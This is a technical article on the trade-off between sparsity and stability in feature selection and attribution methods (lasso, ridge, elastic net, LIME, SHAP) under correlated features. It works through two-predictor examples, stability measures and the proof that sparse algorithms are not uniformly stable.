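# Sparsity versus stability in feature selection and feature attribution under correlated features

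## Methods, terms and the claim

Feature selection and feature attribution are two ways of finding out which inputs a predictive model depends on. A feature, or predictor, is an input variable, such as a patient's age, the activity of a gene or a borrower's income, that a model uses to predict an outcome. Feature selection keeps some features and discards the rest. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction or in the model as a whole. Features are correlated when they rise and fall together. Correlation makes both selection and attribution harder, because models that use different features can then predict about equally well. The correlation ρ measures how closely two features move together. At ρ = 1 they are duplicates up to scale, like the same height in inches and in centimetres.

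A common view is that correlated features force a choice between a short list of features and a stable one. Liu, Xie and Udell (2021) take this view in *ControlBurn*, which presents an algorithm of the same name for pruning a forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) until the remaining trees use only a few features. The algorithm keeps a few features to represent a highly correlated group, and Liu and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily small change to the dataset can change which ones it keeps. They call the trade-off between sparsity and stability "fundamental to machine learning". The lasso, best-subset selection and LIME encourage sparsity, meaning that most features get exactly zero weight, while ridge regression and SHAP are "more stable but not sparse". Having both may require a very large dataset.

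Liu and colleagues' citations support some parts of their claim better than others. For the trade-off, they cite the 2011 paper *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*. Its theorem, whose lasso case *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) also proves, concerns how much a model's loss can change when one training example is removed, not whether the selected features change. For best-subset selection, LIME and SHAP, they cite papers that present the methods, and for ridge regression they cite nothing. For the part about a very large dataset, they cite *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), where LIME has to draw more synthetic points around one input, not use more training examples. Their claim therefore has several parts, which concern different outputs and different kinds of change, and some could hold while others fail.

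### The five methods

In a linear model, the prediction for example $i$ is a weighted sum of its features:

$$\hat{y}_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\,\beta_j$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ and the coefficient $\beta_j$ is its weight. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) gives two reasons for seeking an alternative. Least-squares coefficients often vary a great deal from sample to sample, which hurts prediction, and a model with many non-zero coefficients is hard to interpret.

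His answer, the lasso, adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

Ridge regression, which is older, penalises their squares:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The analyst sets $\lambda$, usually by checking predictions on held-out data, and a larger value shrinks the coefficients more. The elastic net uses both penalties. Best-subset selection minimises the squared error, without a penalty, over all models with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients.

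For example, suppose least squares gives coefficients of 5, 2 and 0.4 to three uncorrelated features, each scaled so that its squared values sum to one. With λ = 1, the lasso moves each coefficient half a unit towards zero and stops at zero, which gives 4.5, 1.5 and 0. Ridge regression with λ = 1 halves all three, to 2.5, 1 and 0.2. Best-subset selection with $k = 2$ keeps the 5 and the 2 unchanged and drops the third feature.

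If a small change in the data raises the third least-squares coefficient from 0.4 to 0.6, its lasso weight rises from 0 to 0.1. The third feature joins the selected set (the features with non-zero weight), but little else changes. Best-subset selection can change much more abruptly. If a small change in the data turns the second and third coefficients from 2.0 and 1.9 into 1.9 and 2.0, the second feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 2.0.

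Statisticians drew roughly this contrast in the 1990s. Breiman (1995), in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, called subset selection unstable and ridge regression very stable, and placed his own method, which both shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, in between. Tibshirani also criticised subset selection because small changes in the data can produce very different models. But he wrote that the lasso "exhibits the stability of ridge regression", whereas Liu and colleagues list it on the opposite side from ridge. The disagreement seems smaller than it looks, because Tibshirani was comparing the lasso with best-subset selection and cared mostly about coefficients and prediction error, while Liu and colleagues care about which features remain when the features are highly correlated. The calculation above does not cover that case because its features are uncorrelated.

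The other two methods explain the predictions of a trained model. LIME treats the model as a black box, fits a linear model to its predictions near one input, and reports the linear model's weights. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and makes it sparse by limiting the linear model to a fixed number of features.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the gap between a prediction and the model's average prediction among all the features. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. SHAP has two versions, which differ in how they remove a feature. Marginal SHAP ignores the feature's correlation with the others, while conditional SHAP accounts for it. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as the conditional version and offer the marginal version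 as an approximation that is easier to compute.

The definition of SHAP guarantees neither stability nor density. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of their kind with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall when a change to the model makes its contribution larger. None of these limits how far the scores move when the training data or the random seed changes. Nor does SHAP always give dense explanations, in which nearly every feature gets some weight. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between $x_j$ and its average. A SHAP explanation of a lasso model therefore gives zero to every feature the lasso dropped, and if a different sample makes the lasso drop a different feature, the explanation changes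 too.

### Why people want few features, and why they want the same ones

The main reason for sparsity is that it makes explanations easier to follow. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. In their example, a doctor sees a short list of symptoms behind a model's diagnosis of flu and can judge whether the list makes medical sense.

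Liu and colleagues also object that tree ensembles share importance among correlated copies of a feature, so each copy scores lower than a single feature would have scored alone. This can push an influential group of features down the ranking and leave a reader with a long list of nearly redundant features. Some features, such as certain medical tests, are also expensive or risky to measure, and a hospital gains nothing by ordering two tests that carry the same information.

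Users don't always need sparsity, though. In gene studies, researchers often want the whole group of genes that act together, and Liu and colleagues concede that their algorithm is bad at finding it because it keeps only one gene from the group.

The argument for stability is that readers act on the selected features. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, give the example of biomedical research, where a selected gene may become the subject of costly follow-up experiments. If a slightly different sample of patients would have led to a different gene, the selected gene may well be an artefact of the data.

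Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation in lending data is typically 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Across 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so the reason an applicant receives could depend on the random seed.

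How much instability matters depends on the decision. For the hospital, it hardly matters which of two redundant tests a method keeps. For the biologist and the rejected applicant, the identity of the feature is itself the finding, so swapping one feature for another is a serious problem.

### What changes, and what should stay the same

"Stable" means little until someone says what changed and which output they compared. People test these methods against four kinds of change.

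The oldest kind is a change in the training data. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the predictors it produces. For best-subset selection, altering a single case can be enough. Breiman was concerned with instability because it reduces accuracy. In his simulations with 30 features, the estimated prediction error of subset selection varied erratically as the number of features grew, making the best model size hard to find, while the curve for ridge regression was smooth.

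Nogueira and colleagues use a harsher test, the bootstrap. They draw as many examples as the dataset has, at random and with replacement, rerun the selection, and repeat the process. Each sample leaves out a little over a third of the original examples on average, so a method that is stable when one example is removed may still be unstable under the bootstrap. Other researchers take random subsamples or add noise.

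A second kind of change keeps the data and retrains the model with a new random seed. This matters for neural networks, which start from random weights, and for tree ensembles that sample rows or columns as they grow. The retrained models belong to a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but may use different features. The lasso and ridge regression have no such randomness, so two runs with the same data and λ normally give the same coefficients. For these two methods, the test does not measure sensitivity to changes in the data.

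One can also keep the model fixed and redraw the explainer's random samples. LIME learns from synthetic points scattered around the input, and a different scatter can give a different explanation of the same prediction. Zhou and colleagues address this when they ask that repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. SHAP estimates that rely on sampling can vary in the same way, but exact SHAP calculations do not. The last kind of change is a small shift in the input itself. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work that built pairs of inputs that look alike to a person and get the same predicted label but very different explanations.

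Stability also depends on whether a researcher compares the predictions, the sizes of the coefficients or attribution scores, the selected set, or the ranking of features by importance. Suppose two correlated features have SHAP scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and retraining changes them to 0.49 and 0.51. The scores have barely changed and both are still nonzero, but the ranking has reversed. Anyone who looks only at the top-ranked feature sees a different explanation.

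Nogueira and colleagues point out that weights can always be converted into a ranking, and a ranking into a subset by choosing how many features to keep, but not the reverse. A dense method therefore becomes sparse when its user looks only at the top few features, and those features may be unstable even if the method's scores are stable.

Definitions of stability in the literature pair these changes and outputs in different ways:

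| Work | Change | Output compared |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Removal of one training example | Loss, at the point where it changes most |
| Breiman (1996) | A small change in the training data | Fitted predictors |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Bootstrap resampling | Selected set |
| Zhou and colleagues | New synthetic points for LIME | Features in the explanation |
| Caraker and colleagues | New training seed | Ranking of features |

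A good result in one row is weak evidence of a good result in another. For example, the ranking can change even when the loss is bounded, because two correlated features can trade places with hardly any effect on the predictions.

### Measuring stability

The simplest measure for selected sets is the Jaccard index, which is the size of the overlap of two sets divided by the size of their union. If one run selects features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another selects 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of the five features selected in total, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. For more than two runs, the usual measure is the average index over all pairs.

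For rankings, the flip rate is how often two runs or two trained models put a pair of features in opposite orders. If 18 of 20 retrained models rank income above debt ratio and 2 rank it below, 36 of the 190 pairs of models disagree, so the flip rate is about 19%. If a share $q$ of all possible retrained models ranks income first, two models chosen at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The worst case is 50%, when both orders are equally likely.

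Ties can badly distort the flip rate. Caraker and colleagues analyse an idealised gradient-boosted model (trees trained one after another, each on the errors of the ones before) in which one feature from each correlated group gets the largest score and the others tie behind it. With two interchangeable features, the flip rate is exactly one half. For a group of $m$ features it is $2/m^2$ if ties do not count as flips, or 8% for five features. But if the analyst breaks ties at random to print a full ranking, the rate is one half for any group size. Two studies of the same models, with groups of five features, could therefore correctly report 8% and 50%. Caraker and colleagues define stability more strictly, counting a ranking as stable only if it is the same for every model.

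A different defect of the Jaccard index is that chance alone can produce a high score. If a method picks 2 of 10 features at random each time, the expected index for two runs is about 0.14. If it picks 8 of 10 at random, the expected index is about 0.67, because two sets of that size must share at least six features. The index can therefore make a less sparse method look more stable than a sparse one merely because it selects more features.

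Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 existing measures for this and four other properties. A good measure, they argue, should

- work for sets of different sizes,
- fall whenever the selection of individual features becomes more variable,
- stay within fixed bounds,
- reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and
- have a constant expected value when the selection is random.

No existing measure had all five, and the Jaccard index fails only the last. Their own measure starts from how often each feature appears. Run the selection $M$ times on $d$ features, let $\hat{p}_f$ be the share of runs that select feature $f$, and let $\bar{k}$ be the average number of features selected. Then

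$$\hat{\Phi} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\left(1-\frac{\bar{k}}{d}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat{p}_f\,(1-\hat{p}_f)$$

The variance $s_f^2$ is zero for a feature that every run or no run selects, and largest for a feature that half of the runs select. The denominator is the average variance expected if each run had picked the same number of features at random. Identical sets give a value of 1, and random selection gives 0 on average, regardless of the number of features.

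The two sets from the earlier example have a Jaccard index of 0.6 regardless of the total number of features. The measure of Nogueira and colleagues, which corrects for chance, is 0.58 if there are 10 features in total and 0.74 if there are 100, because two sets are less likely to share three features by luck when there are more to choose from. If there are only 5, it is −0.25, because two sets of four must then share at least three features, so this overlap is the smallest possible and less than expected by chance.

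The formula is also a special case of Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters. This lets Nogueira and colleagues compute confidence intervals and test whether one method is more stable than another. They use kappa's conventional scale, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent.

Correcting for chance does not account for correlated features. If a method selects a person's height in one sample and the length of the thigh bone in the next, the measure counts this as full disagreement, although the two features carry nearly the same information. Some measures, called adjusted, give partial credit for such swaps. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares six of them with an unadjusted measure on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of 7 features. All six differ strongly from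 the unadjusted measure, and the one that does not correct for chance also differs strongly from the other five. A low score on an unadjusted measure can therefore mean either that a method keeps picking unrelated features or that it keeps switching between near-duplicates.

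## A worked example with two nearly identical predictors

Height and thigh-bone length can replace each other in a selected set because they are nearly indistinguishable in the data. With only two predictors, we can calculate by hand how small a difference determines which one is selected and how much each method magnifies that difference.

Suppose an analyst has standardised both predictors and the outcome to mean zero and variance one. Let ρ be the correlation between the predictors, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be their correlations with the outcome. Half the mean squared error of a linear model is then, apart from a constant,

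$$\tfrac12\beta^\top R\,\beta - c^\top\beta \;=\; \tfrac12\beta_1^2+\tfrac12\beta_2^2+\rho\,\beta_1\beta_2-c_1\beta_1-c_2\beta_2$$

where $R$ is the predictors' correlation matrix. The data enter only through ρ, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The lasso adds the penalty $\lambda(|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|)$, and ridge regression adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2)$. Because the squared error now carries a half, the lasso moves an uncorrelated coefficient by λ, not by λ/2 as in the earlier three-feature example.

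### When the lasso drops a predictor

Let $c_1$ be larger than $c_2$, and let both be larger than λ. If predictor 1 is alone in the model, the best coefficient for it is $\beta_1 = c_1-\lambda$. To see whether predictor 2 should join, consider raising $\beta_2$ slightly above zero. The squared-error part falls at the rate $c_2-\rho(c_1-\lambda)$, which measures how closely predictor 2 tracks whatever predictor 1 has left unexplained. The penalty rises at the rate λ. Predictor 2 therefore stays out when $c_2-\rho(c_1-\lambda)\le\lambda$, which rearranges to

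$$c_1-c_2 \;\ge\; (1-\rho)(c_1-\lambda)$$

Making $\beta_2$ negative must also fail to lower the objective, which requires the gap $c_1-c_2$ to be at most $(1-\rho)(c_1-\lambda)+2\lambda$. This limit matters only when predictor 1 is far better than predictor 2. Because the objective is convex, no other combination of coefficients gives a lower value once both conditions hold.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. Take $c_1=0.80$ and λ = 0.3. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.5, the lasso drops predictor 2 when its correlation with the outcome is 0.55 or lower. If the predictors have a correlation of 0.99, that threshold rises to 0.795.

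Now let ρ = 0.99, λ = 0.3 and $c=(0.80, 0.79)$. The gap of 0.01 exceeds the threshold of 0.005, so the lasso gives (0.50, 0). Swapping the two correlations gives (0, 0.50). Tuning λ does not help, since any value from about 0.001 up to 0.8 leaves predictor 2 out. *Geometric Approach and Closed Exact Formulae for the Lasso* (Dragović and Gajić, 2024) solves the two-predictor case with a fixed budget for the sum of absolute coefficients instead of a penalty λ. Its formulas give the whole budget to one predictor when the least-squares coefficients differ by more than the budget and also add up to more than it. With a budget of 0.50, the solution here is also (0.50, 0), because the least-squares coefficients differ by 1.0 and add up to 0.80.

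The table applies the same swap to the other methods. Best-subset selection is limited to one predictor, and the elastic net uses 0.3 for both penalties. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in predictions between the models fitted before and after the swap, evaluated on the same examples and measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Method | Coefficients at $c$ = (0.80, 0.79) | Coefficients at $c$ = (0.79, 0.80) | Typical change in predictions |
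|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.90, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.90) | 0.141 |
| Best subset of one | (0.80, 0) | (0, 0.80) | 0.113 |
| Lasso | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) | 0.071 |
| Ridge regression | (0.363, 0.331) | (0.331, 0.363) | 0.005 |
| Elastic net | (0.232, 0.200) | (0.200, 0.232) | 0.005 |

Least squares gives both predictors a weight, so it is dense, and yet its coefficients move the most. They even change sign. Density alone therefore does nothing for stability. What separates ridge regression from least squares is the squared penalty, and the formula for the difference between the two coefficients shows its effect:

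$$\beta_1-\beta_2=\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho+\lambda}$$

In least squares, λ = 0 and the denominator is 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the gap by 100. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.3 raises the denominator to 0.31, which reduces that factor to about three.

In the same formula, the difference between the two ridge coefficients has the same sign as $c_1-c_2$ for any penalty, so the ranking of the predictors flips when their correlations with the outcome change order. The coefficients barely change, but the top-ranked predictor changes just as it does with the lasso. A ranking by marginal SHAP scores would normally flip too.

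The lasso still changes less abruptly than best-subset selection, as it did with uncorrelated features. With $c_1$ held at 0.80, the lasso still gives (0.50, 0) when $c_2$ rises to 0.795. It gives about (0.40, 0.10) at 0.797 and splits the weight evenly at 0.80, and by about 0.805 predictor 2 has all of it. Tibshirani's remark that the lasso has the stability of ridge regression is right about continuity, but with ρ = 0.99 the weights change so steeply that in practice the change looks much like a jump.

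### The flat direction of the loss

Tibshirani's picture of why the lasso sets coefficients to zero also explains the switching. On a plane with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ as axes, the points with equal squared error form ellipses centred on the least-squares solution. The lasso restricts the coefficients to a square with its corners on the axes, and its solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the square touches it. If that point is a corner, one coefficient is exactly zero. Ridge regression restricts the coefficients to a circle, which has no corners.

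For two standardised predictors, the ellipses always lie at 45 degrees to the axes, and ρ determines how elongated they are. Dragović and Gajić compute the curvature of the squared error as 1 + ρ when both coefficients rise together and 1 − ρ when one rises as the other falls. With ρ = 0.99 these are 1.99 and 0.01, so the ellipses are 14 times as long as they are wide. Starting from the least-squares solution, moving weight from one predictor to the other raises the squared error about 200 times less than adding the same weight to each.

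The long axis of the ellipses runs parallel to the edge of the square that joins (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50). All points on that edge have the same lasso penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect how the two predictors share the weight. The split depends only on the squared error, which is nearly flat along the edge, so a slight shift of the ellipses moves the point of contact from one corner to the other. With a circular budget, the curvature keeps the point of contact near the middle.

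Tibshirani's two-predictor example shows ridge regression pulling the coefficients of correlated predictors towards each other. He generated 100 noise-free data points from $y = 6x_1+3x_2$, with correlations between the predictors from 0 to 0.90, and gradually tightened the budgets. The lasso estimates followed the same path at every correlation. The ridge estimates depended on the correlation, and when it was high, a coefficient could grow for a while as the budget shrank. He credits Jerome Friedman with the explanation that equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. In the table above, ridge regression likewise raised predictor 2's weight from −0.10 to 0.33.

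### The predictions hardly change

When the lasso switches from predictor 1 to predictor 2, its predictions change from $0.5x_1$ to $0.5x_2$, which have a correlation of 0.99. On the original data, the mean squared error is 0.46 with the wrong predictor and 0.45 with the right one.

*Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (Tibshirani and Taylor, 2012) shows that if the outcomes change and the predictors don't, the lasso's fitted values move no further than the outcomes in Euclidean distance, however correlated the predictors are. Going from coefficients of (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.50) moves the fitted values by 0.071 standard deviations, so the outcomes must change by at least that much to cause the complete switch. At ρ = 0.9999 the minimum drops to 0.007. Least squares has the same guarantee, so the result is no reason to prefer the lasso, but it does show that the lasso's fitted values can be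 stable even when its selection is not.

Stable predictions can still be inaccurate. Hebiri and Lederer (2012), in *How Correlations Influence Lasso Prediction*, tested accuracy by simulating 20 observations of 40 predictors, four of which mattered. They then added 39 noisy copies of every predictor, or 1,560 extra columns. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average prediction error at the best λ was about the same with and without the copies. The best λ depended on how close the copies were: 3.63 for near-exact copies and 4.77 for looser ones. They could find the best λ because they knew the true coefficients, but an analyst with real data has to estimate it. Their result therefore shows what the lasso can achieve under strong correlation, not how often it does. They take it as given that correlation harms selection and coefficient estimation.

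### The elastic net and its grouping effect

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed combining the lasso and ridge penalties so that a model could drop useless predictors and still keep correlated ones together. They had gene studies in mind, which measure thousands of genes but often have fewer than 100 samples. The lasso suits such data poorly because it can select at most as many genes as there are samples, and from a highly correlated group it "tends to select only one variable".

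If the two predictors are exact duplicates (ρ = 1), the lasso has no unique solution, because the weights (0.50, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.10, 0.40) fit equally well and have equal penalties. The fitted values are still unique, which *Choosing the Dictionary and Penalty for IV-LASSO* (2026) also relies on. Any strictly convex penalty, such as the ridge or elastic-net penalty, gives the duplicates equal weights. If the weights differed, replacing both with their average would leave the predictions unchanged and lower the penalty, so the unequal weights could not have been the best.

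For predictors that are close but not identical, Zou and Hastie bound the difference. When the elastic net gives two predictors non-zero weights of the same sign,

$$|\beta_i-\beta_j| \;\le\; \frac{\|y\|\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the ridge part of the penalty and $\|y\|$ is the Euclidean length of the outcome vector, after scaling each predictor to length one. (Their printed theorem has the sum of absolute outcomes instead, which is larger, but the proof establishes this tighter version.) At the solution, the derivative with respect to each non-zero weight is zero. Subtracting one of these equations from the other cancels the lasso penalty and leaves $\lambda_2(\beta_i-\beta_j)$ equal to the inner product of $x_i-x_j$ with the residuals. The vector $x_i-x_j$ has length $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and the residuals are no longer than $y$ itself.

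This is a worst-case bound and can be very loose. In the example, with the outcome also scaled to length one, it allows a difference of up to 0.47, but the actual difference is 0.032. The bound covers the case where the residuals line up exactly with the difference between the predictors, and here they are almost unrelated to it. At ρ = 0.9999 the bound would be 0.047 and would start to be useful.

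Zou and Hastie found that applying both penalties shrinks the coefficients twice, so they correct for this by multiplying the result by $1+\lambda_2$. In the example, (0.232, 0.200) becomes (0.302, 0.260). They also prove that the corrected elastic net is the lasso with every correlation between predictors divided by $1+\lambda_2$, which reduces the example's correlation from 0.99 to 0.76.

Putting 0.76 into the lasso's drop rule raises the threshold from 0.005 to 0.119, so the elastic net would drop predictor 2 only if its correlation with the outcome were below about 0.68. But that correlation must be at least 0.71, because predictor 2 has a correlation of 0.99 with predictor 1, so with these penalties the elastic net always keeps both. It can still drop a predictor that is uncorrelated with these two if that predictor's correlation with the outcome is below 0.3.

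Zou and Hastie illustrate the effect with two independent hidden factors. The outcome depends strongly on one factor and weakly on the other, and the analyst observes three noisy versions of each, some with the sign reversed. With 100 observations, the lasso's coefficients changed erratically as the penalty varied and did not show which predictors shared a factor. The elastic net's coefficients changed more smoothly and separated the three predictors based on the strong factor from the three based on the weak one.

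In a larger simulation, 15 relevant predictors formed three groups with correlations of about 0.99 within each group, alongside 25 irrelevant predictors. The lasso selected a median of 11 predictors and the elastic net 16, and the elastic net's median prediction error was 27% lower. With the elastic net, however, an analyst who wants one representative from each group gets the whole group, and the ranking within the group is as unstable as it was with ridge regression.

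### How much data the lasso needs to keep both

By the drop rule, the lasso keeps both predictors when the gap between $c_1$ and $c_2$ is below the threshold. Whether this happens for two equally useful predictors depends on how much the gap varies from sample to sample. So the lasso does not always keep exactly one predictor from a correlated group, although people often repeat Zou and Hastie's "tends to select only one" as if it did.

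What follows is a rough calculation for this example and not a published result. Suppose both predictors have the same true correlation $c$ with the outcome, so that any gap in a sample is noise. The sample gap is the average of $(x_1-x_2)\,y$ over $n$ examples. The variable $x_1-x_2$ has variance $2(1-\rho)$, so the standard deviation of the gap is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where σ, which is at most 1, is the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the two predictors leave unexplained. The threshold is $(1-\rho)(c-\lambda)$. As ρ approaches 1, the noise shrinks with the square root of 1 − ρ, while the threshold shrinks with 1 − ρ itself, so the noise wins unless $n$ grows. The lasso reliably keeps both predictors only if

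$$n \;\gg\; \frac{2\sigma^2}{(1-\rho)(c-\lambda)^2}$$

For fixed $c$ and λ, $n$ must therefore be large compared with 1/(1 − ρ). The table uses $c=0.80$ and λ = 0.3, with the noise treated as normally distributed.

| ρ | Largest gap at which the lasso keeps both | Chance of keeping both with 100 examples | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | about 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 45% | about 1,100 |
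| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 15% | about 11,000 |

When the lasso keeps only one of the two predictors, it is equally likely to keep either. This agrees with the simulations in *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020), where the lasso seemed to choose at random between two highly correlated important predictors.

The weights are still unstable when both predictors are kept. With ρ = 0.99 and 1,100 examples, each predictor would ideally get a weight of 0.25, but the difference between the two weights has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a split like 0.38 and 0.12 is common. Each predictor is equally likely to rank first at any sample size, because neither is better.

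More data has a different effect if one predictor is slightly better. Suppose the true correlations are 0.80 and 0.79, again with ρ = 0.99. With 100 examples, predictor 1 alone would be selected in about 72% of samples, both predictors in 24%, and predictor 2 alone in 4%. With 1,100 examples, predictor 1 alone would be selected in about 97% of samples. Here a large dataset gives a model that is both sparse and stable, as Liu and colleagues suggest it might. When the two predictors are equally good, a large dataset stabilises the selected set only by making it less sparse.

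The "exactly one" pattern does hold for part of the range of λ. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved what they believe is the first precise version of it. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on an observed feature. The analyst sees this feature and two noisy copies of the hidden variable. For each copy, the probability that the lasso selects it first and the observed feature second approaches one half as the sample grows.

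In Faletto and Bien's model, the copies become more alike as the sample grows, but slowly enough that $n(1-\rho)$ still increases, so the rough calculation seems to predict that both copies enter. This is compatible with their result because they look at values of λ just below the copies' own strength, where $c-\lambda$ is close to zero and the threshold is tiny. They also point out that if there are no more features than examples, some lasso models, typically those with a small λ, contain every member of a correlated group.

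More data does not always help once there are more than two predictors. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that when an irrelevant predictor is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart however much data there is and whatever λ is. For example, suppose two uncorrelated predictors each have a coefficient of $b$, and a third has no effect but a correlation of 0.7 with both. The third predictor's correlation with the outcome is $1.4b$, compared with $b$ for each relevant predictor. If the lasso kept only the two relevant predictors, shrinking each coefficient to $b-\lambda$, the third would have a correlation of $1.4\lambda$ with what they leave unexplained. Because this is more than λ, the lasso includes the irrelevant predictor at every λ that selects anything, even with unlimited data.

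## The proof that sparse algorithms are not stable, and its limits

Liu and colleagues base their trade-off on a theorem about loss, not selected sets. The theorem shows that removing a single training example can make the lasso's loss jump, whereas in the worked example the lasso swapped one near-copy for the other and its predictions barely moved. The proof is correct and takes only a few lines, but its implications for ordinary correlated data depend on the kind of stability it uses and the data set it constructs.

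### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the property in question. Let $A_S$ be the model that an algorithm learns from a training set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $A_{S\setminus i}$ be the model it learns without example $i$. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

$$|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta$$

for every possible training set $S$, every example $i$ in it and every test point $z$, where ℓ is the loss. There is no averaging anywhere in this definition. One bad combination of training set, removed example and test point is enough to make β large.

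Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted a guarantee on unseen data. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

$$R\;\le\;R_{\text{emp}}+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on new data and $R_{\text{emp}}$ is the average loss on the training data. The term $4n\beta$ decides whether the bound is any use. If β shrinks like 1/n, this term stays constant and the whole gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. If β doesn't shrink at all, the bound gets worse as the data grow.

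Ridge regression is on the good side of this line. When it minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, Bousquet and Elisseeff obtain

$$\beta\le\frac{2\kappa^2B^2}{\lambda n}$$

for outcomes between 0 and $B$ and feature vectors no longer than κ. (The constant assumes that the predictions also stay between 0 and $B$. Without that it is larger, but the bound still shrinks like 1/n.) Removing one example changes the average loss by an amount of order 1/n. The squared penalty curves the objective in every direction, including the flat one between two near-copies, so the minimum can move only a short way in response.

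The guarantee is weak in practice when λ is small. Take $\kappa=B=M=1$ and δ = 0.05. With λ = 1, expected loss exceeds training loss by at most 0.35 with 1,000 examples and 0.035 with 100,000. With λ = 0.01, the bound at 100,000 examples is about 3, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that λ must stay well above $1/\sqrt n$ for the bound to be useful, and that no theory ensures this. An analyst who tunes λ on held-out data may therefore have no useful guarantee for ridge regression either.

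### The proof for the lasso

Xu and colleagues define the trivial bound as the largest loss the lasso can incur on a point whose true outcome is zero, if an adversary chooses both the training data and the point. They prove that the lasso's β is at least the trivial bound for a problem with half as many features, whatever the number of examples.

1. Take the training data $(y, X)$ and the point $z$ that attain the trivial bound, and let $w$ be the lasso's weights on those data.
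2. Duplicate every column, so that the features are $(X, X)$. The weights $(w,0)$ and $(0,w)$ now give the same predictions on all the training data and have the same penalty, so both are optimal.
3. Add one example whose outcome is 0, with zeros in the original columns and $z$ in the duplicate columns. The weights $(w,0)$ predict it perfectly, so they remain optimal. The new example can't make any other solution better than it was.
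4. Remove that example again. Now $(0,w)$ is an optimal solution too. On the removed example it predicts $z^\top w$ where the truth is 0, and its loss there is the trivial bound.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, and the outcome equals the feature. With λ = 0.3, in the worked example's scaling, the lasso gives the feature a weight of 0.7. Now suppose there are two copies of the feature, and one added example where copy 1 is 0, copy 2 is 1 and the outcome is 0. With this example in the training set, the lasso puts about 0.7 on copy 1 and nothing on copy 2, so its loss on the example is zero. Without it, the lasso may put 0.7 on copy 2, and the squared error on the example is then 0.49. These losses are the same whether there are a hundred other examples or a million.

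Ridge regression gives the two duplicate features equal weights, so neither $(w,0)$ nor $(0,w)$ is a ridge solution and the proof does not apply. On the same data with λ = 0.3, removing the extra example changes the ridge loss there by about 0.007 with 100 other examples and about 0.0008 with 1,000.

### The general theorem

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, the paper that Liu and colleagues cite, extended the result from the lasso to a whole class of methods. They summarise it by writing that "a sparse algorithm cannot be stable and vice versa". Everything here turns on the word "sparse", and Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that contains the theorem and its proof, gives an exact definition. An algorithm *identifies redundant features* if, for every data set, at least one of its optimal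 solutions $w^*$ satisfies

$$a_i=a_j\;\Rightarrow\;w^*_i\,w^*_j=0\qquad\text{for all } i\neq j$$

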